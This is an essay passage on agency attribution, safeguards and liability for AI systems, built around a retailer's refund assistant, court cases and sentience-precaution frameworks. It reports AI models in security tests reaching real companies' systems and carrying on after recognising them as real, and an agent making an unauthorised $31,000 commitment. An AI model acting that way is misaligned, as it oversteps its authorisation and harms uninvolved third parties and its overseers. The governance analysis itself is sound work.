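The evaluator now puts the probability that the support assistant steers towards closed tickets at 2% to 20%. Whether to add safeguards also depends on what the retailer and its customers would lose if the evaluator guessed wrong. Treating an agent as a tool is usually the more harmful mistake when choosing safeguards, but treating a tool as an agent is usually worse when deciding who is responsible for damage.

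An evaluator can judge each mistake by how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it and how soon somebody notices. A $30 refund to the wrong person is a small loss, and the retailer bears it. A stranger reading a customer database is worse, because nobody can make the stranger forget what they read and the customers never agreed to the risk.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

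In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's disclosure, on 21 July, concerned Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. It published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

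In each run, the model's security exercise was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

The most serious outcome came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 obtained one company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems, and the model got further into the infrastructure of a security company that it had not set out to attack. An internal research model compromised one of the third organisation's applications.

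These companies, which had no part in the tests, can replace stolen credentials but cannot take back what a model has already read. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the disclosure had noticed nothing. Harm can keep growing while it goes unnoticed, which is a large part of what makes missing safeguards damaging.

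### Whether a wrong label caused the harm

A rough check is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if everyone had classified the system correctly. Here it almost certainly would have. Anthropic was running these tests because it thought its models might be able to plan and carry out attacks, and the machines would still have been online if everyone there had agreed that Claude was an agent.

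Anthropic blames the misconfiguration, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means the match between a model's aims and what people want from it. It concedes that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp, but it found no evidence in these runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published.

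The details of the runs make the line look even less sharp. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The same misconfiguration let all three models out, so the fact that only one stopped reflects a difference in propensity. As Anthropic also warns, this is weak evidence that newer models behave better, because the three models faced different situations and two of them appear in only one run each.

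By Anthropic's account, the Claude models used a path out of the test environment that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape isolation. Fortune nonetheless reported that the Claude models "broke out of" the environment (Nolan, 2026). That description may lead someone to retrain the model and leave the next network misconfigured. But someone who blames only the network setting may forget that Opus 4.7 kept going.

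Under-attribution may still have played a small part. Anthropic says that a test environment with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and that it has to change how it thinks about such threats. Nobody had validated every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs in real time. Anthropic thinks either measure could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and both are sensible for any system that may act on its own. The disclosures are therefore good evidence of harm from missing safeguards but weak evidence of harm from wrong labels.

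The evaluator of the support assistant could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the copy of the shop still has a live link to the payment provider, 300 test refunds of $50 each will cost the retailer $15,000, whether the assistant is an agent or a tool.

### What needless safeguards cost

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. That was prudent, but nobody learns what the next model can do while the tests are off. The drawbacks of caution are easy to overlook because companies publish reports when a missing safeguard lets something through, but not when a safeguard delays a refund by three days.

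Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's complaints each month end in a refund of $50 or less. If staff had to approve each refund and spent three minutes on it, the work would take 100 hours a month, or $48,000 a year at $40 an hour. A customer who complained on Friday evening would also have to wait until Monday for money that the assistant could have sent at once. The retailer bought the assistant largely to avoid this expense and delay.

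Requiring a reviewer to approve every refund can also make the checks worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of the 2,000 refunds are wrong. A monitoring program flags 200 payments, including 30 of the wrong ones, and a reviewer who spends six minutes on each catches 27 of those 30. A reviewer who has to hurry through all 2,000 might catch only 16 of the 40. Reviewing every refund would then cost more and stop fewer bad payments. A diligent reviewer might do much better, but attention is limited, and the evaluator should take into account how much of it each safeguard requires.

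Yao (2026) warns in *Acting with AI* that people often treat a system that adjusts to their feedback as a competent partner, and then trust it more and supervise it less. Calling the assistant an agent is meant to encourage caution, but it could have this effect on the retailer's staff.

Under the lighter arrangement, the retailer keeps logs and a reviewer looks only at flagged payments. This takes 240 hours a year and costs $9,600. Setting up the software and losing a few impatient customers might bring the total to $20,000, which the retailer would lose if the tool didn't need these safeguards.

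Omitting them from an agent could cost far more. Even if the engineers had corrected every misreading of policy that the tests revealed, an assistant that steers towards closed tickets would find other grounds for paying refunds, whereas a tool would stay corrected. In the invented test, a quarter of complaints ended in a forbidden refund. At that rate, 4,000 complaints a month would lead to 1,000 forbidden refunds, and at an average of $30 each the retailer would lose $30,000 a month. If nobody noticed until the annual audit, the refunds would total $360,000. The retailer would also have to work out without logs which payments were wrong, and make amends to customers who had wanted their parcels traced. If that cost $120,000, the total loss would be $480,000.

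The $480,000 depends mainly on how long the problem goes unnoticed. If an accountant spotted it after two months, the retailer would have lost $60,000 in refunds instead of $360,000. The figure is also based on the safeguards preventing the whole loss, which is optimistic. The $20,000 doesn't account for any fraud the reviewer catches, so safeguards on a tool may cost less than that, or even pay for themselves. Even with these corrections, needless safeguards are unlikely to be the more expensive mistake, as long as they stay light.

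### An airline and its chatbot

The costs are different when customers have already lost money and someone must be held responsible. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page explaining that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked flights there and back, applied within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

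In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued, according to tribunal member Christopher Rivers, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". That was his interpretation of an argument the airline never explained, so the decision does not show that Air Canada claimed its chatbot was a person.

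Rivers rejected the defence. He regarded the chatbot as part of the website and saw no difference between a wrong answer from it and one on a static page. The airline owed its customers reasonable care to keep its information accurate and had not taken it. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

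Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need any. He could decide who had to pay without deciding whether the chatbot was more like a search page or an employee. In his comment on the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman considers it important because it reaffirms a well-established principle about organisations' responsibility.

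One small claim is limited evidence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The chatbot also only supplied information, while the support assistant pays out money and chooses its own steps. The retailer could therefore try to argue that no web page has ever done what its assistant did. That argument would not be enough in California. According to Yao, the state law AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

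If Air Canada's argument had succeeded, Moffatt could have pursued only software that owned nothing. Other customers would have run into the same problem individually, each losing too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and the airline would have had less reason to correct the chatbot. Over-attributing agency to the chatbot would have left the losses with customers, who were least able to prevent the mistake.

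### Attributing conduct without granting status

Chan and colleagues disagree that it's safest to deny that AI systems have any agency. They compare the people behind an AI system to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also warn that people who think AI agency is impossible will fail to notice when they are handing over control.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, develop a legal version of this position. They reject both the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they have no minds and the view that sufficiently autonomous systems should become legal subjects. They argue that intent in law has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), an American court held a man to the sale of his farm, though he said he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably led the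 buyer to believe he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" conclude without human review, and the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent.

Gervais and Nay therefore separate a system's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. A court could treat the support assistant's promise of a refund as intentional, and hold the retailer to it, without asking whether the assistant meant what it wrote or giving it any rights. The retailer may then have to honour a promise it neither wanted nor foresaw, but Gervais and Nay answer that agency law already binds employers and other principals in this way. Their answer is persuasive for a $30 refund but less so for criminal punishment, where blame matters much more.

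Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry more about people who use a system's autonomy to avoid responsibility. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other programs that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the programs. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool.

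To get past the shield, Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine three observable features of the system: its goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety architecture as a stand-in for the care somebody took. The court then puts these findings into a causal diagram and traces responsibility back to developers, deployers and users, without having to find the system guilty of anything.

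For the support assistant, evidence about the retailer's care would be the easiest to collect, because it depends on whether the retailer had a $50 limit, logs and a working approval step. Goal-directedness is the weak point, because the score depends on which goal the observer tests for. The retailer's lawyers could commission a test for "follow company policy" and the customer's lawyers one for "close the ticket", and both might get a respectable score.

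Sometimes a person's contribution to a harm can't be separated from the system's. For such harms, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that the law stop trying to trace fault and instead apply strict or no-fault liability to whole enterprises or sectors. Customers would get compensation without proving who was careless. But a retailer with good safeguards might pay as much as one with none, unless the scheme rewards better safeguards.

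Yao keeps the search for fault but looks at the relationship between the person and the system, not just the system. If the person controls every step, the system is a tool, and the ordinary law of defective products applies. If the person sets the aim and the system plans the steps, the two have something like a joint plan, and the court has to ask what the person authorised. If the system changes its own subgoals without checking with anyone, which Yao calls autonomous drift, strict product liability and the rules about employees who stray from their work apply.

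One of Yao's examples shows how much can depend on authorisation. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he had not authorised. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

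The main evidence in such a dispute is the log of what the person asked for and what the system did. A retailer that saved money by not keeping logs might be unable to show that a refund departed from its instructions. Under-attribution when choosing safeguards would then also make it harder to determine responsibility later.

### Whom people blame

Even if lawyers agree that a company is responsible for its software, jurors and customers may disagree. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants read an invented story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. Participants rated the user and the system from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

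One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided for itself. The average ratings were:

| What the AI system decides | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user tells it to hack accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The means: the user only asks for money | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

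The user's blame dropped by 37 points when the system chose the means. Letting it also choose the goal made hardly any further difference, which is surprising because a system that decides by itself to seek power seems far more independent than one looking for a way to make money. Part of the 37-point drop comes from the user's innocence rather than the system's autonomy, since the user asked for a crime in the first version and only for money in the second.

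Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. Participants held the person more responsible than the AI system, whether the system instructed the person to hack accounts or the person instructed the system to. People seem to expect a human to refuse more than they expect software to.

When the story included the developer, participants considered the developer a major cause, whether it had ignored its safety test results or failed to run the tests. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that blame will shift from people to the AI system. But including the developer lowered the ratings of the user and left those of the AI system about the same.

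Another experiment described the system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user's request was the same. A retailer could apparently look less responsible by describing its assistant as two programs instead of one.

The participants gave opinions about a fictional crime and had no money at stake. None of the experiments included a company that, like the retailer, neither built the model nor typed the request. The experiments do suggest that describing a system as more autonomous can shift blame away from the person who used it, even when the law would not.

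### One label for every decision

Suppose the support assistant keeps telling customers that they can return opened goods, and the retailer treats it as answerable for its own statements, so no manager has the job of correcting them. If 1,000 customers believe the assistant and lose $200 each, they lose $200,000 in total. Disputes and lost business cost another $100,000. Wrongly shifting responsibility to a tool therefore costs $300,000. A retailer that accepted responsibility would have corrected the assistant after the first few complaints.

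The opposite mistake is to withhold responsibility from an agent that could bear some of it. The retailer might spend money looking for a culprit among its staff and discipline a manager who could not have prevented what happened. Suppose this costs $30,000. The customers get their money back either way. This estimate favors the idea that the assistant could answer for itself, since under current law, as Mukherjee and Chang note, an AI system is property and has no legal duties.

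An evaluator who wants one label for all purposes has to use it for both decisions. The table gives the combined loss in thousands of dollars, assuming for simplicity that the two losses can be added together.

| Policy | If the assistant is a tool | If it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Tool" throughout: no safeguards, retailer responsible | 0 | 480 + 30 = 510 |
| "Agent" throughout: safeguards, assistant responsible | 20 + 300 = 320 | 0 |
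| Safeguards, retailer responsible | 20 | 30 |
| No safeguards, assistant responsible | 300 | 480 |

With safeguards in place and the retailer responsible, the loss is at most $30,000. The retailer would then treat the assistant as an agent for one purpose and as a tool for the other. This is consistent because the retailer is choosing between actions, not stating a theory of what the assistant is. Using one label for both purposes would turn out better if the label were right, but much worse if it were wrong.

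The comparison doesn't depend much on exact figures, as long as light safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm they prevent, and customers lose more than the retailer does when nobody accepts responsibility. The first condition could fail for a different system. In software that warns doctors about a failing heart, for example, a safeguard that delays every warning by an hour might be the most harmful mistake.

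### Whether the assistant could be wronged

These sums leave out the assistant's own interests, if it has any. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems may realistically become conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future. They suggest that either property might make a system a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. They claim that there is substantial uncertainty, and don't assert that any present system is a moral patient.

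Robust agency corresponds roughly to Sebo's intentional and rational levels, so a system that only steers towards an outcome doesn't have it. The argument depends on two premises. The ethical premise is that a being with robust agency matters morally even if it feels nothing. The computational premise is that certain kinds of planning and reasoning are enough for robust agency, and that AI systems may soon plan and reason in these ways.

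The ethical premise gets some support from theories on which fulfilled desires make a life go better. If somebody deletes a system halfway through a project it wants to finish, something has gone badly for the system on these theories, even though it never feels disappointed. Human desires can also go unfulfilled without the person noticing. A man whose friends betray him behind his back seems worse off even if he never finds out.

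Many philosophers would reply that the betrayed man is still somebody who can feel. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), treats the capacity for suffering and enjoyment as a precondition for having interests. On his view, thwarting a system that feels nothing harms nobody, however well it plans. The disagreement is about whether an unfelt harm needs a victim who could have felt something, which no test of the assistant will settle.

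Barandiaran and Almendros claim that nothing is at stake for a language model when it fails. This challenges the premise about computing, although their claim is about agency, not welfare. If a system's goals are never its own, sophisticated planning may not be enough for the kind of agency that matters. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, raises a practical objection in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He warns that people will come to believe that AI systems are conscious and campaign for their rights, to the detriment of human beings. His argument is mainly about apparent consciousness, so it applies less directly to agency.

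If the assistant did matter morally, ignoring its interests could be a serious wrong, repeated across every copy of the system. The wrong might also go undetected, because a developer can train a model to write that it is content or miserable, whatever the truth is. Treating the assistant as if it mattered when it doesn't takes time and money from people and animals who certainly have interests. It could also weaken the safeguards, if the retailer hesitated to shut down a misbehaving assistant for the assistant's sake. Wasted money is a permanent but limited loss, whereas a legal right is hard to withdraw once people are used to it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has presented these two risks as a dilemma.

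Neither mistake can be given a sensible dollar figure. The retailer's accounts offer no way to measure harm to the assistant, and an invented number would only hide the disagreement between Singer and his opponents. Long, Sebo and colleagues ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, which costs little at this stage. The assistant's profile lists intentionality as "not established", so the evaluator can leave the assistant's welfare out of the refund decision and reconsider if the developer reports new evidence. When the retailer replaces the assistant, it could archive the notes file for as long as data-protection law allows instead of deleting it. Storage costs almost nothing, and a customer with a disputed refund may need the notes anyway.

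## Precautionary rules taken from work on sentience

Lawmakers have as much trouble estimating harm to animals as an evaluator has estimating harm to the support assistant. Cooks boil lobsters alive, for example, and nobody has proved that lobsters feel pain. Philosophers have worked out rules for acting without such proof, and an evaluator can adapt them to decisions about agency.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch's 2017 paper *Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* applies a principle from environmental policy to animals whose sentience (the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure) is in doubt. The principle holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective protection. Birch's standard of evidence requires that sound experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience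 in at least one species of an order, such as the decapods (crabs, lobsters and their relatives). Once an order meets that standard, his rule says that animal protection law should cover all of it.

Decapods meet the standard. Experiments by Robert Elwood suggest that they weigh an unpleasant stimulus against other things they want, rather than always fleeing it. In 2021 a group led by Birch advised the British government to protect decapods, octopuses and their relatives, and the government agreed, as Sebo (2024) recounts in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) argues that the resulting Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 shows that precautionary reasoning can become enforceable policy.

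The 2017 rule would work badly for software if copied literally. The support assistant tries something else when the tracking page is down, which is arguably one credible indicator that it pursues a goal, so the evaluator could stop looking for evidence. The rule would then extend to the assistant's whole "order", which might mean every product built on the same model, including the ones that only draft replies.

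### Sentience candidates

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) sets out a more gradual framework that also covers brain-injured patients, fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI. It opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when an inflammation of the brain left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could type again, she reported that she had been terrified and had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

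Decision-makers facing such cases should stop asking "Is it sentient?", Birch (2025) suggests in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*. They should ask whether the system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence meets two conditions:

- It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the system.
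- It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design precautions and assess them.

An investigation priority does not yet qualify as a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one, and human activity already affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it became a candidate. Birch counts adult insects as candidates, and spiders and insect larvae as investigation priorities.

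To use these categories, scientists only have to agree on which theories of consciousness deserve attention when somebody has to act, not on which theory is correct. Birch's range runs from theories that require a part of the frontal lobe found in primates to theories on which a midbrain, or an insect structure that does the same job, is enough. It excludes the idea that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced.

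Three principles connect the categories to action. The first is that people ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if the precautions are less than proportionate. The second is that it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put a sentience candidate at risk without considering which precautions would be proportionate, and that people should reach a decision rather than leave the matter open indefinitely. The third is that proportionality must be judged through an informed, democratic and inclusive process, and reassessed whenever significant new evidence appears.

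Candidacy therefore starts a discussion but does not determine its outcome. Birch notes that if dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, people might still conclude that no measure to help them would be proportionate.

### How much caution

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for treating a being that may or may not be sentient. An incautionary principle permits people to treat it as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. An expected-value principle requires them to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the last two more plausible than the first. He accepts that either would give many beings at least partial moral status. He also accepts that either would make morality more demanding, and its requirements harder to know, than people might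 have thought.

For a being with a 5% chance of sentience, the incautionary principle requires nothing, the precautionary principle requires full consideration, and the expected-value principle gives the being's interests 5% of their full weight. Birch's framework is less demanding than this precautionary principle because it doesn't require people to treat a sentience candidate as sentient, only to ask what they should do in case it is.

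Evaluators also need to know how small a chance is worth discussing. Sebo sets the threshold at one in a thousand or lower for a being that might matter morally. Birch declines to give a number, and Sebo suspects Birch has a higher one in mind. British officials often use a probability scale on which "realistic possibility" starts at 40%, which Birch considers unwarranted.

### Deciding what is proportionate

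Birch breaks proportionality into four tests, which he applies in order:

1. Permissibility in principle: the response is compatible with human rights law and with society's shared values.
2. Adequacy: it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would.
3. Reasonable necessity: it imposes no harms or costs beyond those that adequacy requires.
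4. Consistency: it fits the way people treat comparable risks, or they can justify the difference, and it doesn't create a new risk serious enough to make them want to undo it.

Experts can estimate how much a response would reduce a risk, but what counts as acceptable is a question of values. Birch argues that when Britain closed its schools in March 2020, scientific advisers had implicitly judged that the harm to children weighed less than the danger of running out of intensive-care beds. He thinks a small group of advisers shouldn't settle such a conflict with their own values, though he doesn't claim that their judgment was wrong.

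He would give the job to a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population. They would hear the experts together, deliberate in groups of 10 to 25 and then reconvene to vote. Animals and patients who can't speak couldn't attend, so the panel could co-opt people to speak for them. Elected politicians would still make the law. To stop experts from steering the result by choosing the options, the organisers would publish the shortlist in advance, and outside groups could force them to add to it.

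Birch suggests that companies and other organisations that can't afford a full panel apply the tests in small groups that include some members of the public. Someone deciding alone can at least ask whether the decision would stand up before such a panel, although Birch considers this a poor substitute.

### A parallel rule for agency

The following rule adapts Birch's framework, but Birch does not propose it himself. He derives his precautions from the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering, not from a general belief in caution, so this rule needs its own starting point. A suitable one is the duty not to expose other people to harm through recklessness or negligence. This duty has at least as much support as the duty to spare crabs gratuitous suffering, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case applied a version of it when it asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

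A system is an agency candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. First, it implies a realistic possibility that the system steers towards a particular outcome at other people's expense, and ignoring this possibility would be irresponsible when deciding the system's permissions. Second, it is detailed enough about how harm could come about for people to design and assess safeguards. A system that doesn't meet these conditions is an investigation priority if further tests could plausibly make it a candidate and it has, or will soon have, access that would then call for safeguards.

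*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on the legal liability of AI agents, also defines them by their behaviour and uses words like "want" in a purely behaviourist sense.

Several kinds of behaviour would be evidence of a realistic possibility of agency, unless a simple rule predicts them equally well. The assistant might find another way to close a ticket after the retailer blocks the first. It might break a policy whenever doing so closes a ticket sooner, but otherwise follow it. This is the nearest parallel to a crab that puts up with something unpleasant for the sake of something else. Or its choices might still serve the goal after the evaluator changes which action does so, as in the complaints where a tracking link is sometimes faster than a refund.

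The assistant's tools and notes file show how much damage steering could do, but they aren't evidence of steering, because a plain script could have both. Lane and Clayton (2026), in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, propose a similar two-step approach for animals. One set of criteria establishes that an animal's welfare is at stake, and a profile across five dimensions of experience then maps what is at stake for that kind of animal. Here, an agency profile can map what is at stake once the tests have established that something is.

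The evaluator estimates a 2% to 20% probability that the assistant steers towards closed tickets, based on one set of lost-parcel complaints. That would make the assistant an agency candidate under a threshold of one in a thousand, but not under the British officials' 40% standard. The one-in-a-thousand threshold is too low for a rule meant to respond to evidence. Even the most sceptical colleague put the probability at 1% before testing, so the assistant would have passed without any evidence.

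The second condition is easy to meet, since the harm would clearly be forbidden refunds and untraced parcels. The first is a close call, because the test results are weak evidence and only double the odds that the assistant steers towards closed tickets. It seems right to call the assistant a candidate with low confidence, because this only commits the retailer to discussing safeguards. The assistant should lose the status if it goes on paying refunds when a tracking link would close the ticket faster.

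### Three responses for the support assistant

Suppose the retailer brings together two complaints staff, an accountant and four customers to consider three responses. The lightest is the earlier arrangement of logs, monitoring and review of flagged payments, plus a weekly check of the totals, and costs about $20,000 a year. The middle one requires staff to approve every refund and costs $48,000 a year. The strictest is to take the assistant out of service until it passes further tests. If staff then spent ten minutes on each of 4,000 complaints a month, the work would take 8,000 hours a year and cost $320,000.

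All three are permissible in principle, provided the logs comply with data-protection law. To judge whether they are adequate, the group has to decide how much it is willing to lose before somebody notices a problem, and it settles on $10,000. An assistant that steered towards closed tickets would pay out about $360,000 a year in forbidden refunds, or $7,000 a week, so a weekly check would catch the problem within that limit if the pattern was visible. It should be visible, because the monitoring program would flag around 190 payments a week instead of 46 if it flagged wrong and correct refunds at the same rates as before.

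| Response | Cost per year | Adequate? | Reasonably necessary? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, monitoring, weekly check | $20,000 | Yes: about $7,000 lost before anyone notices | Yes | Yes, if new human staff get similar checks |
| Staff approve every refund | $48,000 | Yes, if somebody counts the refusals | No: a cheaper response is adequate | Not reached |
| Out of service until cleared | $320,000 | Yes | No | Not reached |

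Only the lightest response passes. The consistency test compares the retailer's treatment of the assistant with its treatment of a new clerk, about whom it also knows little. If new clerks can issue $50 refunds subject to spot checks, the assistant can reasonably work under the same arrangement. If they need a supervisor's signature for their first month, the retailer has to explain why the assistant doesn't.

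The result depends heavily on the amounts. With a refund limit of $5,000 and proportionally larger payments, a week of forbidden refunds would cost about $700,000, and a weekly check would be far from adequate. Hurried approvals wouldn't be adequate either, since they missed 24 of 40 wrong refunds in the earlier figures. The cheapest adequate response might then be to restore the $50 limit.

An evaluator working alone might have set the $10,000 figure without noticing that it was a judgement about values. The retailer loses money when the assistant pays too much, but customers have to wait through a weekend when staff must approve every payment, so the customers in the group might accept more risk than the accountant. Birch also wants rules for AI to be developed ahead of the technology. For the retailer, this would mean discussing safeguards for the address-change tool before the engineers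 connect it.

### Where the analogy fails

Precaution about sentience protects the system, whereas precaution about agency mostly protects other people from it. This makes agency easier to deal with in one respect, because a customer, unlike a crab, can tell a panel what they would regard as enough protection. The difference also weakens the argument for caution when the stakes are low. Boiling a sentient animal alive is clearly much worse than needlessly stunning an insentient one, even without exact figures. In the refund decision, however, the retailer can express most of the losses on both sides in dollars, so it might do better to estimate them directly, as rules that weigh expected harm require, than to ask whether the assistant has crossed a threshold.

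The two kinds of doubt also differ in how far research can reduce them. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that precaution about AI sentience fails because research can't reduce the doubt enough. Any estimate of the probability that an AI system is sentient has a wide margin of error, and if that margin spans the threshold for precautions, nobody can apply the rule with confidence. He argues that better tests won't help much because consciousness itself resists scientific explanation.

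The assistant's range of 2% to 20% has the same defect if the threshold is 10%. But the evaluator can narrow the range by running the tracking-link complaints next week, because ordinary testing adds evidence about what a system steers towards.

McClelland proposes to avoid the problem by asking whether an AI system has any states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. This question is easier because researchers can look for such states without first explaining consciousness. A system with none can't be sentient, just as sharks, which have monochromatic vision, don't experience colour whether or not they are conscious. The same approach works for agency. An assistant can do harm with refunds only if it steers towards a bad outcome and has the means to pay them. If the retailer removes the refund tool, that risk is gone, and nobody needs to find out what the assistant was steering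 towards.

The analogy is also weaker because Bainbridge's doctors were uncertain about a fact, since she was in pain whether or not they knew it. If the assistant is a borderline case of an agent, there may be no such fact, which is why the definition of an agency candidate refers to steering towards a particular outcome. The contrast isn't absolute, since Birch acknowledges that some materialists expect "sentience" to split into several more precise concepts. He thinks they can accept his framework for now because no replacement is ready.

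### When the two kinds of precaution conflict

Evidence that a system pursues goals autonomously can support both restricting it and protecting it, and stronger evidence strengthens both cases. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for institutional safeguards for a system's benefit when its moral status is uncertain and it pursues goals autonomously, models itself and responds to norms. The proposal includes a limited form of legal agency. An evaluator worried about the refunds a system might issue would treat the same autonomous goal pursuit as a reason to take permissions away.

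How serious the conflict is depends partly on what gives a being moral standing. Sebo thinks an AI system with agency deserves consideration because agency might be enough for moral standing and because the system might be sentient. He reports that Birch has expressed doubt about this kind of argument, although Birch co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which makes a similar one. If only sentience matters, and the assistant has no states that would be pleasant or unpleasant if it were conscious, the retailer can restrict it without wronging it.

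Birch's consistency test can be applied to the remaining cases. In the pandemic, closing schools and keeping them open both risked serious harm. He recommends looking first for a response that is proportionate to both risks, and judging which risk is worse only if no such response exists.

For example, erasing the assistant's notes file after every session would stop a policy invented by a customer on Monday from affecting somebody else on Thursday. But if the assistant had projects of its own, it might rely mostly on the file to continue them from one day to the next. Having staff check new notes before the assistant can use them protects customers about as well and erases only the notes that are wrong. For a shutdown, there may be no such compromise. If there is strong evidence that a system is harming people and only speculation that it has interests, protecting the people should take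 priority.

### Whether precaution forbids too much

Critics of precaution object that somebody can imagine a disaster for any new technology, so a cautious society would ban everything. Birch agrees that rules that ban an activity at the first sign of risk are a mistake. In his framework, the first credible sign starts a debate, and the test of reasonable necessity then rules out excessive responses. In 2018, for example, the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides that researchers had credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies, but not all synthetic pesticides. In the assistant's case, the test likewise ruled out two of the three responses because they were stricter than necessary.

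The answer is sound, but much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "enough". Birch admits that his principles are thin and describes the tests as a procedure, not a decision rule. Two groups could apply the tests honestly to the same assistant and choose different safeguards because one accepts a loss of $10,000 and the other accepts only $1,000.

John Adenitire raises the opposite objection, that the framework may forbid too little. According to Sebo, the objection is that Birch looks for reforms acceptable under every reasonable view, which in effect gives a veto to anyone whose reasonable view favours the status quo. A retailer that sincerely saw its assistant as a mere tool could use such a veto to avoid all safeguards. Birch's requirement that people reach a decision reduces this risk, because his panels can decide by majority vote.

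### Whether everything becomes a candidate

Birch requires substantial positive evidence before something counts as a sentience candidate. He argues that failing to rule out sentience is too low a bar because nobody can conclusively rule it out even in a plant or a chatbot, so the test would currently exclude nothing. Courts already reason this way about brain death when they let doctors remove organs for transplant without hearing arguments that all living tissue might feel something. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* comes closer to the low bar, because it justifies safeguards by arguing that nobody can rule out the system's moral relevance, but the three traits it requires still exclude most software.

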